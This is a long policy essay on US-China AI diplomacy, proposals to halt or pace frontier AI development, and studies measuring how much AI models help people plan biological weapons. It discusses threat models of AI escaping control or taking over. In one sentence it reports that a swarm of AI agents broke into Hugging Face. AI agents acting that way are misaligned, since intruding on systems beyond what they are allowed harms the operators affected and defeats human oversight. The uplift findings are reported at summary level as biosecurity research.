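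By July the two governments were planning AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first such dialogue under Trump. The talks took place in New York that September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced them on September 24, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides, according to Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The ministry gave no details about the AI discussion.

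Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed to a continuing dialogue and to the incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials had announced plans for the line before the leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Each government published its own version on September 26. The American version is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its AI passage, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree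 to establish AI dialogue* (2026), contains the same two commitments. It uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout and puts the next round in November.

The difference in names could matter. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", a term Trump dislikes because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. If "super intelligence" is just his term for AI, the texts match. But most specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, and an ordinary open-weight model could give dangerous help with biology long before it met that description. An official who wanted to avoid reporting such a model could argue that the channel didn't cover it.

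Neither text gives any detail about biology, cyberattacks or military AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details" and the summit as having produced no major breakthroughs. The two sides did agree to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Two days later, Guo said China was willing to continue the AI dialogue, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for global AI governance (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

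### Shenzhen and the November session

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by the Chinese state broadcaster's commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. This person said the September talks had been short of time, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. They needed to define a "major risk" and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what should follow if one side failed to report. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a say in AI governance.

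Bessent's list only partly overlapped with this. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations on November 10 that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date for the session.

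Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Three accounts of what they agreed on AI have come out, and they don't match very well:

- Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and favoured at least "minimum guardrails", but hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) relates.
- The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention guardrails or military AI.
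- Bessent said on November 20 that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions.

Bessent's description of the understanding varied. According to AsiaOne, he spoke in one sentence of "any military decisions" and elsewhere only of major military actions or operations. The difference matters because a system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator would break the broader rule, but perhaps not the narrower one. If the understanding is real and covers conventional weapons, it counts against McGuire's view that nuclear weapons are a unique case. But the public evidence for it is an American official's television interview, and Xi's general remark about human control falls well short of confirming it.

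It isn't clear whether the November session took place. Xinhua's account of the summit doesn't mention one, and on November 24 Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that it had happened. The Korea Times took the White House's "next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen summit, so American officials may count the leaders' conversation there as the session. That conversation covered superintelligence, guardrails and human control in general terms, and no published account shows that the leaders discussed biology. Bessent's remark in May about non-state actors is the closest either government has come to mentioning biology in public statements about the dialogue.

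Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for the meeting is the tariff cuts and the fate of the tariff truce. Neither government has published an AI agenda. The two leaders could still use the meeting to set a date for the missing session or agree on rules for the incident channel.

### A warning sent through the channel

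Suppose in early 2027 CAISI tests an open-weight model that a Chinese developer released three weeks earlier. CAISI finds that the model gives untrained people serious help towards a biological weapon. Thousands of people have already downloaded the model. The US government decides to use the incident channel.

It would first have to decide whether this is an incident. Nobody has attacked anyone, and the model has not escaped. Yuyuan Tantian's examples were of models that get out of control, but a model that answers a dangerous question is doing what its user asked. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said each government would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, whereas here the Americans would be reporting on a Chinese model. The two governments also have not published a threshold, so they could accept the same test results and still disagree about how much help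 from a model is serious.

Each government also needs people to send and receive warnings. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the dialogue. His Chinese counterpart is a vice premier in charge of trade talks. In January 2025, RAND noted that China had no single official counterpart to the American testing institute, although several bodies did similar work. The governments haven't said which offices will staff the channel, or whether anyone there will know enough biology to understand a warning.

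Deciding what to put in a warning is difficult too. If the Americans say only that the model is dangerous, Chinese experts can't check the claim. If they send the test questions and the model's answers, they spread the dangerous information and reveal how they test. Members of Congress are also campaigning to get Chinese models out of American companies, so Chinese officials might see a warning that would lead to the withdrawal of a popular Chinese product as part of that campaign. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche worries about an even worse misunderstanding, in which one side mistakes a technical failure for an attack.

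If Beijing believes the warning, the developer could take down its own copy, ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove theirs, and delay its next model. Both governments could alert DNA suppliers and health agencies. Nothing published so far obliges anyone to take these steps or even to reply. If a week passed without a reply, Washington wouldn't know whether Chinese experts were checking the results or had ignored them.

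If the dangerous model is instead American and closed, its developer could tighten the safeguards within hours. The US government might then see no reason to tell Beijing, since a report would embarrass the company and reveal some of what its model can do. The United States has as much reason as China to avoid answering Yuyuan Tantian's question about the consequences of not reporting.

A short protocol would deal with most of this. It could name an office on each side with biologists on call, count the discovery of a dangerous ability as an incident no matter who built the model, and require a first reply within a day or two. Experts could agree in advance on how to describe a test result without describing the weapon, and the two sides could practise with an invented case. These steps would satisfy RAND's concern about leaking technology and leave each country free to build whatever models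 it liked.

### Whether talks produce only statements

Critics can fairly object that the United States and China have been talking about AI since 2024 and have so far produced mostly statements. The record consists of a sentence about nuclear weapons, an incident channel with no published rules, "minimum guardrails" that nobody has defined, and a military understanding that only one side has described. A statement can also do harm if it persuades people that the governments have dealt with a problem they have only mentioned.

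But a warning can be useful without a treaty or any means of enforcement. If Beijing tells Washington that someone has stripped the safeguards from a particular model, American agencies can test the model themselves. A promise to stop training a model, by contrast, is worth little if the other side secretly continues. McGuire's doubts about Chinese compliance therefore apply much more strongly to such promises than to a hotline for sharing warnings.

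Cooperation has also required few American concessions so far. The Commerce Department announced tighter chip restrictions on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still called for coordination on AI safety, so the United States evidently didn't have to give up export controls to keep the conversation going. This may not last, since the same officials handle AI and trade, and either government could offer progress on one in return for concessions on the other. The Chinese foreign ministry calls the AI dialogue "integral" to a stable relationship with the United States, which also suggests that the dialogue would suffer if the relationship did. Giving the incident channel its own staff, outside the trade talks, would partly protect it from these pressures.

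Another reason for patience, according to RAND, is that earlier contact between experts helped the United States share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact made sharing it with China and Pakistan harder. This history supports holding regular meetings between specialists. Three summits in a year, with one known working session between the heads of two trade teams, provide little contact of that kind.

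None of the limited proposals would do much about a danger that both sides understood if one side thought it would lose too much by avoiding it. Sharing information doesn't by itself reduce what that side would lose by waiting. Chinese officials could attend every session, accept the American evidence on biological misuse and still let a developer release a risky model because its competitors were about to release theirs. American officials could do the same.

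### Britain's Manchester Compact

An epidemic would also harm other countries, and Britain wants to include them in an agreement on AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 30, 2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that he wants international principles before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

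The Compact is only a proposal, and the two countries that matter most both have reasons to resist it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI. China would rather work through the United Nations, where developing countries have more votes. Independent checks are probably the hardest part for both to accept, and human oversight the easiest, since Trump and Xi have already endorsed some form of it.

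The part on disclosing incidents could help the bilateral channel most. It would give Britain and other governments with their own testing institutes a way to report a dangerous model, whichever country it came from. Washington and Beijing might also find a third country's definition of a serious incident easier to accept than each other's.

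## The case for binding limits on advanced AI

Washington or Beijing can learn through talks that a model is dangerous, but talks don't stop anyone from building the next one. Supporters of binding limits think each government will let its laboratories take risks as long as it expects the other to do the same, so they want the two countries to slow or halt frontier development together. Most of them worry more about superintelligence than biological weapons, but a halt would still matter for biological weapons because it would keep developers from training models more capable than today's.

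### How a race could hurt both countries

The security argument for binding limits is that an AI race endangers the countries in it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that an American rush to build human-level AI could end in a Chinese victory, a war, or both countries losing control of what their laboratories had built.

A war could start because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A government can photograph its rival's missiles but has to guess what an unreleased model can do, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Leaders might also strike early if they thought the other side's AI would soon make their nuclear weapons useless. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this scenario, however. Leaders may well dismiss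 superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over something that looks harmless.

Winning the race does not protect a country from losing control of AI. If an American laboratory builds a superintelligent system that pursues goals nobody intended, the system endangers Americans as much as everyone else. Racing makes this more likely, because a laboratory that stops to check its model may fall behind one that doesn't. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about something nobody has observed, but governments take precautions against disasters that are much less likely.

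If the danger is real, restraint by both countries could serve each of them even if neither trusts the other. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) applies this reasoning to Beijing. The Communist Party wants to stay in power, and it probably thinks it has its own laboratories under control. But it has reason to fear that an American company, under pressure from investors, will rush out an uncontrollable model. Americans have a similar worry about Chinese models, so each government has a selfish interest in the other's restraint. Both would still be tempted to cheat, so any agreement would need inspections.

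### A draft treaty to halt development

The most detailed proposal for a halt is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it, so their agreement would forbid anyone to build it until companies can make it safe.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its Executive Council. Other states with great power or particular leverage over AI could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. They hope nearly every country would sign the agreement. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the two powers alone might last a couple of years before someone else did.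 Members would get security and access to AI for permitted uses, while countries that refused to join could face export controls and sanctions. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could disrupt the project by other means, presumably including sabotage or force.

The draft measures training in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Its main rules are:

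- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 operations.
- Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to monitor. Specialised uses such as self-driving cars are exempt.

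These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the draft would allow. Renting the chips for a training run at the upper limit would cost roughly $1 million to $2 million, so the ban would affect small companies as well as large ones. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale.

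The agreement includes a research ban because a limit on computing power becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without permission. A single idea can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, few enough for governments to keep track of. That may be true, but research is much harder to detect than a data centre, and after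 a few years the agreement would depend on stopping the research.

They also accept that neither government is worried enough to sign. They would build up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. But they wouldn't wait until models become clearly dangerous, because governments would then have to control how people use those models as well as how developers train new ones.

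### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, proposes a slowdown with a planned restart. The project is an American non-profit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either extinction or a permanent concentration of power. The new one describes what its forecasters think should happen instead, which they call Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains its main steps:

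- In 2029, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. They locate nearly all existing chips, take control of the supply of new ones and move them into data centres that both can inspect. New training stops while they negotiate.
- In the early 2030s, companies in both countries resume training under a shared ceiling on ability, which the two governments raise together.
- In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the most gifted humans. Large numbers of these systems work on how to make more powerful ones safe.
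- Around 2040, if the work has succeeded, development towards superintelligence restarts.

The AI Futures Project projects that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement, so the plan would delay it by ten years. Companies would have to make all their AI research public, which would let each government see what the other's laboratories were doing and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

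The restart is the main difference from the draft treaty, which could last for decades. Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons for not waiting that long. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. China or the United States might hide some chips (the forecasters estimate 1.5 percent) and use them to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and methods improve, small laboratories could eventually do what now takes a vast data centre.

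The AI Futures Project doesn't dismiss a full halt, which it calls Plan S. In a passage quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the forecasters say the choice depends on whether the deal would last and whether studying more capable systems would help make them safe. Someone who expects a stable deal and sees little safety benefit in studying more capable systems should prefer the halt. The forecasters expect even a well-run halt to risk collapsing within a decade or so, but nobody has tried this kind of treaty.

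To guard against the deal collapsing, Plan A would also have China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its computers before the other could seize them, and neither could race ahead. Congress seems unlikely to approve this. The scenario deliberately assumes that America makes good decisions while China acts as it really would, so it tests whether Beijing might accept such a deal but is little guide to whether Washington would.

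### When the limits would end

Neither government is likely to sign an agreement without knowing how it could leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, deal with exit. They mostly set out how a member can withdraw before the goal is reached, and none defines a point of success at which the treaty would end.

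The draft superintelligence agreement suggests some conditions for lifting its limits. These include a research field with years of success in solving safety problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a cautious international project to build advanced AI. But somebody has to decide when the world has met them. Finke considers a council of experts, but governments might refuse to let it overrule their own view of the risk. A period without serious AI incidents would be an easier condition to check. However, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident, and a good safety record with today's models wouldn't prove that stronger ones were safe.

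Finke therefore suggests putting the limits in place first and settling the conditions later. The plan assumes a cap on computing power that China and the members of NATO have signed, and it has four parts:

1. The limits take effect, and members set up an organisation to work out when they can safely relax them.
2. Over the next five years, it proposes conditions that deal with AI escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society.
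3. If the members accept the conditions, they can raise the cap in steps as the conditions are met.
4. If they can't agree, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A member could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke mainly has in mind a country outside the agreement starting to build a data centre large enough to rival the members' own. The fastest such centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when the work began could respond in time. If there were no such country, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

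This is a more realistic bargain than an open-ended halt, because each government would know the longest it might have to wait. But it gives a lot of power to whichever government most wants to resume. That government could reject every set of conditions, refuse the extension and be free to race after five years. Scher and colleagues' version would be harder to get governments to sign because it would be harder to escape in this way.

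### Slowing down without stopping

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks for much less. It urges the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by September, according to the Center for American Progress, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The letter doesn't say how pacing would work, and neither company began a formal pause.

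The Center wanted American officials to raise the idea at that month's talks with China. It suggested that the two governments define what kind of "genuine security threat" would require them to slow down, and publish their research on keeping AI under control. The Trump–Xi summit produced the incident channel, which the Center had also proposed, but no public commitment to pacing.

Amodei gave the idea more detail. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says two things changed his mind that summer. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

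1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He defines pacing as giving companies time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have done so. It doesn't mean halting training.

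*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block dangerous models. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomes the waiting period but estimates that by itself it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He estimates that Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait would cause a delay of about two weeks if the company kept it up. The estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement.

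Amodei wants Washington to seek China's cooperation on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he has praised the plan for the incident channel. He opposes a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that careful developers can make AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. His case for the export controls also depends on timing. In an essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026) in January, he argued that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years.

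Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland stems from how long they think safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, far more than the American lead over China could provide, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with Beijing. If Beijing insisted on racing, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. That is too short even for the year or two Amodei wants, so Amodei's plan also needs either Chinese cooperation or export controls that lengthen the lead considerably.

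Amodei asks China to help make AI safe while the United States keeps China behind, which may not appeal to Beijing. Plan A instead offers China a tie, which the plan's supporters think would be attractive to the country that is currently losing. Chinese leaders might accept Amodei's terms for a narrow danger such as biological weapons, where staying behind doesn't affect the bargain much, but they have less reason to accept them for the speed of AI development as a whole.

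Critics have also objected to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to give the decisions to a government, which Amodei's November essay does in part. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has shown it. He also asks why anyone should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest.

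### What a halt would cost

Sick people have the most obvious reason to object to a long halt. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of one that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a halt lasting decades would leave a great many people to die of diseases that AI could have cured. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using current AI and that specialised systems could continue to improve, but those may not produce the same cures. Plan A meets the objection better because it resumes development early. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, note that even with its slowdown, the plan has the economy roughly doubling every year. People who doubt that AI will soon have such dramatic effects will doubt both the benefits and the danger.

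American officials object more to losing their advantage. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Bessent said on September 8, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress. An agreement that binds both countries answers the objection that China won't pause, but it doesn't preserve the American lead. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up the lead, since extra chips are of little use to a country that can't use them for large training runs. Plan A goes further and would make public the research that keeps American companies ahead. Supporters reply that a lead in building something uncontrollable isn't worth having. That persuades only people who already accept the danger, and Bessent evidently wants to keep the lead.

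A halt could also concentrate power. The draft treaty would put AI chips in monitored facilities, let governments keep track of researchers, and give two countries the leading role in decisions that affect everyone. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They would limit the new powers with narrow legal authority and public reporting. These safeguards might work in the United States, but a list of AI scientists for the state to interview is more worrying in China, where courts and newspapers can't check the party.

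Countries outside the agreement become a bigger problem over time. The United States and China dominate the supply of chips and could probably keep a government that stays out from building a frontier model for some years. But as training gets cheaper, more countries could try, and the members would have to choose between letting them and stopping them by force. Enforcing the agreement could then lead to the kind of war over AI that it was partly meant to prevent. The research ban is meant to keep outsiders from catching up, and Finke's withdrawal clause lets members respond if they do.

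### The models a pause can't recall

A pause would do the least about models people have already downloaded. Even if Moonshot signed an agreement and never trained another model, people could still misuse the copies of Kimi K3 they already had. Finke expects a compute agreement to leave people free to use AI at least as powerful as today's.

Limits on training wouldn't keep these models from becoming more dangerous either. People can learn to use the same model better, connect it to scientific software or train it a little further. Under the draft treaty, monitoring would begin at training runs costing perhaps $10,000 to $20,000, so inspectors probably wouldn't notice a job like the $4,400 one that the House committees described for Zhipu's newest model.

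The limit on unmonitored chips might help slightly. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, and sixteen H100s have a little under 1.3 terabytes of memory in total. The largest open models would therefore be awkward to run in private, but many smaller ones would fit easily.

However, a pause could keep the next open model from being more dangerous than the last. The AI Futures Project advises against releasing frontier weights at all, partly because terrorists could use a highly capable open model to design a biological weapon. Following this advice would require China's leading developers to change how they do business. In Plan A, the agreement comes only in 2029, and by then these developers could have published several more generations of models.

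For biology, the value of a pause depends on what released models can already do. If they give an untrained person little help with making a biological weapon, stopping soon might keep that help small. If they already give serious help, a pause comes too late to prevent it, and protection would have to come from measures that work whatever model the attacker has, such as DNA screening, disease surveillance and vaccines.

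## How much AI helps in making a biological weapon

The best AI models answer virology questions better than most virologists, and they can help trained biologists write better plans. No published study shows that a model can take an untrained person from an idea to a working biological weapon. Most of the dispute is about how much of the improvement people show on paper with a model's help would carry over to laboratory work.

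A trial from November 2026 shows how hard it is to measure AI's help in making a biological weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes 20 novices who tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Some had help from Reflection's new model, Beam, and others from Moonshot's Kimi K3. The median score was zero in both groups. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, so it compared Beam with K3 and not with a search engine. The result therefore reveals little about how much either model helps. Because at least half of each group scored zero, the test would also probably miss a modest difference between the models.

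### How researchers measure uplift

Knowledge tests give a model questions or computer tasks and compare its score with human experts' scores. They are cheap to run and easy to repeat with each new model, but they don't measure whether a person could use the model's answers.

Written-plan trials test whether a model helps people plan an attack or a laboratory procedure. Researchers let only some participants use a model, and experts grade all the plans. Nobody carries out the plans, so the grades are the experts' opinions about what would work.

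In laboratory trials, people do harmless work that needs the same skills as making a biological weapon. These trials are the most realistic tests, but they are slow and expensive. Researchers usually supply the equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and volunteers may give up sooner than a committed terrorist.

Any measure of uplift has to compare what people can do with a model to what they can do without it. If a novice with a model completes 40 percent of a task, the model may have helped a lot or not at all, depending on how much a similar novice completes with a search engine.

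### What models know, and what novices get out of them

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access average 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent when Anthropic tested it in September 2026.

Models can also do some of the computer work that surrounds an experiment. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models three tasks in designing and assembling DNA, and every model beat the median human expert on all three. In a small laboratory check, a robot running code from one of OpenAI's models assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. But the tasks required programming as well as biology, and some of the experts' mistakes were in their code.

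Models do much worse when they have to put the steps together. *BenchBench-Cloning*, published in October 2026, tests whether they can design a complete procedure for copying and combining DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent overall. It had ten attempts at each of 50 protocol-writing tasks and never solved 14. Models failed more often because they left out checks that an experienced molecular biologist makes routinely, and seldom because they lacked basic knowledge. This suggests that they are more useful to someone who would notice the missing checks.

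*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied how much AI models help novices. Ten people without a science background answered difficult biology questions over two months, with models for some questions and only the internet for others. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computer task each, either with or without models. The models dated from the first half of 2025.

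Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is well above 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. However, the novices had an advantage in that comparison because they had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

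A ratio like 4.16 also doesn't show how well people performed. Going from 5 percent to 21 percent is about the same improvement by this measure as going from 20 percent to 83 percent, but only the second person would usually get an answer right. Most participants said that safeguards gave them little trouble. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so people with more practice at using them might gain more.

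### Plans on paper

The largest recent trial of written attack plans found that AI gave no material uplift in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which was conducted for Amazon and had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The 139 participants in the biology group had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the field. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

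One group planned with only the internet and another with an unreleased Amazon model. A third group wrote a plan using the internet and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. They put the average chance that a biological plan made with the model would cause mass casualties as low as 2.6 percent. Only the radiological plans improved enough to count as material uplift. Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model more widely.

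To count in this trial, an improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. The biology result is therefore good evidence against a large effect on these people's plans, but not against a smaller one.

Earlier trials also found that AI helped little. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a mild improvement that could have been due to chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference in quality between attack plans made with and without AI. Both trials used models from 2023, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

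The effect has been clearer among trained biologists. For its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked people with PhD-level training to write a virology protocol, and graders counted the critical failures in each. People using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 11.6 for those with only the internet, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's release. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's own tests, adds that nobody produced a complete protocol and gives averages of 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Since the older model did better, a difference of about one failure may be chance, but chance is less likely to explain the drop from 11.6 to 4.3.

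A single uncorrected mistake can stop an experiment, so despite this drop, a protocol with four critical failures may be as useless as one with twelve. But a biologist with a laboratory can find out what went wrong and try again, and four problems take less time to fix than twelve. The trial ended with a written protocol, so it couldn't measure how much the drop would help someone in a laboratory.

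In June, Anthropic had five three-person teams, each including a PhD biologist, plan a biological catastrophe with Claude Mythos 5. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. The model did better in a defensive exercise. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to work out how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders thought the work would normally have taken 40 to 95 working days.

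Every team had the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, not a measured difference. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, although one team without a specialist outscored a specialist team on every measure. With so few teams, the safest conclusion is that the model made specialist training matter less for this task.

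### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether this help carries over to laboratory work. In Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience were given up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

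The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

Other results favoured the models, with people who used them succeeding more often on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without. Those with models also finished that task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and model users had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Participants in both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells is more useful than reading about it.

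Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

### Why an interval that includes 1 settles so little

If the statistical model is right, there is a 95 percent chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. A ratio of 0.74 would mean that people with AI were about a quarter less likely to succeed than people without it, perhaps because bad advice misled them. A ratio of 2.62 would mean that they were more than two and a half times as likely to succeed.

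The interval includes both 1, which would mean no uplift, and 2.5, so the trial gives little support for either dismissing the danger or raising the alarm. The values inside the interval aren't equally likely, however. Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5 percent, so some benefit is likely but not certain.

The trial was also unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. The actual rates were much lower, and they calculate that this left the trial with about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have done better than the internet group.

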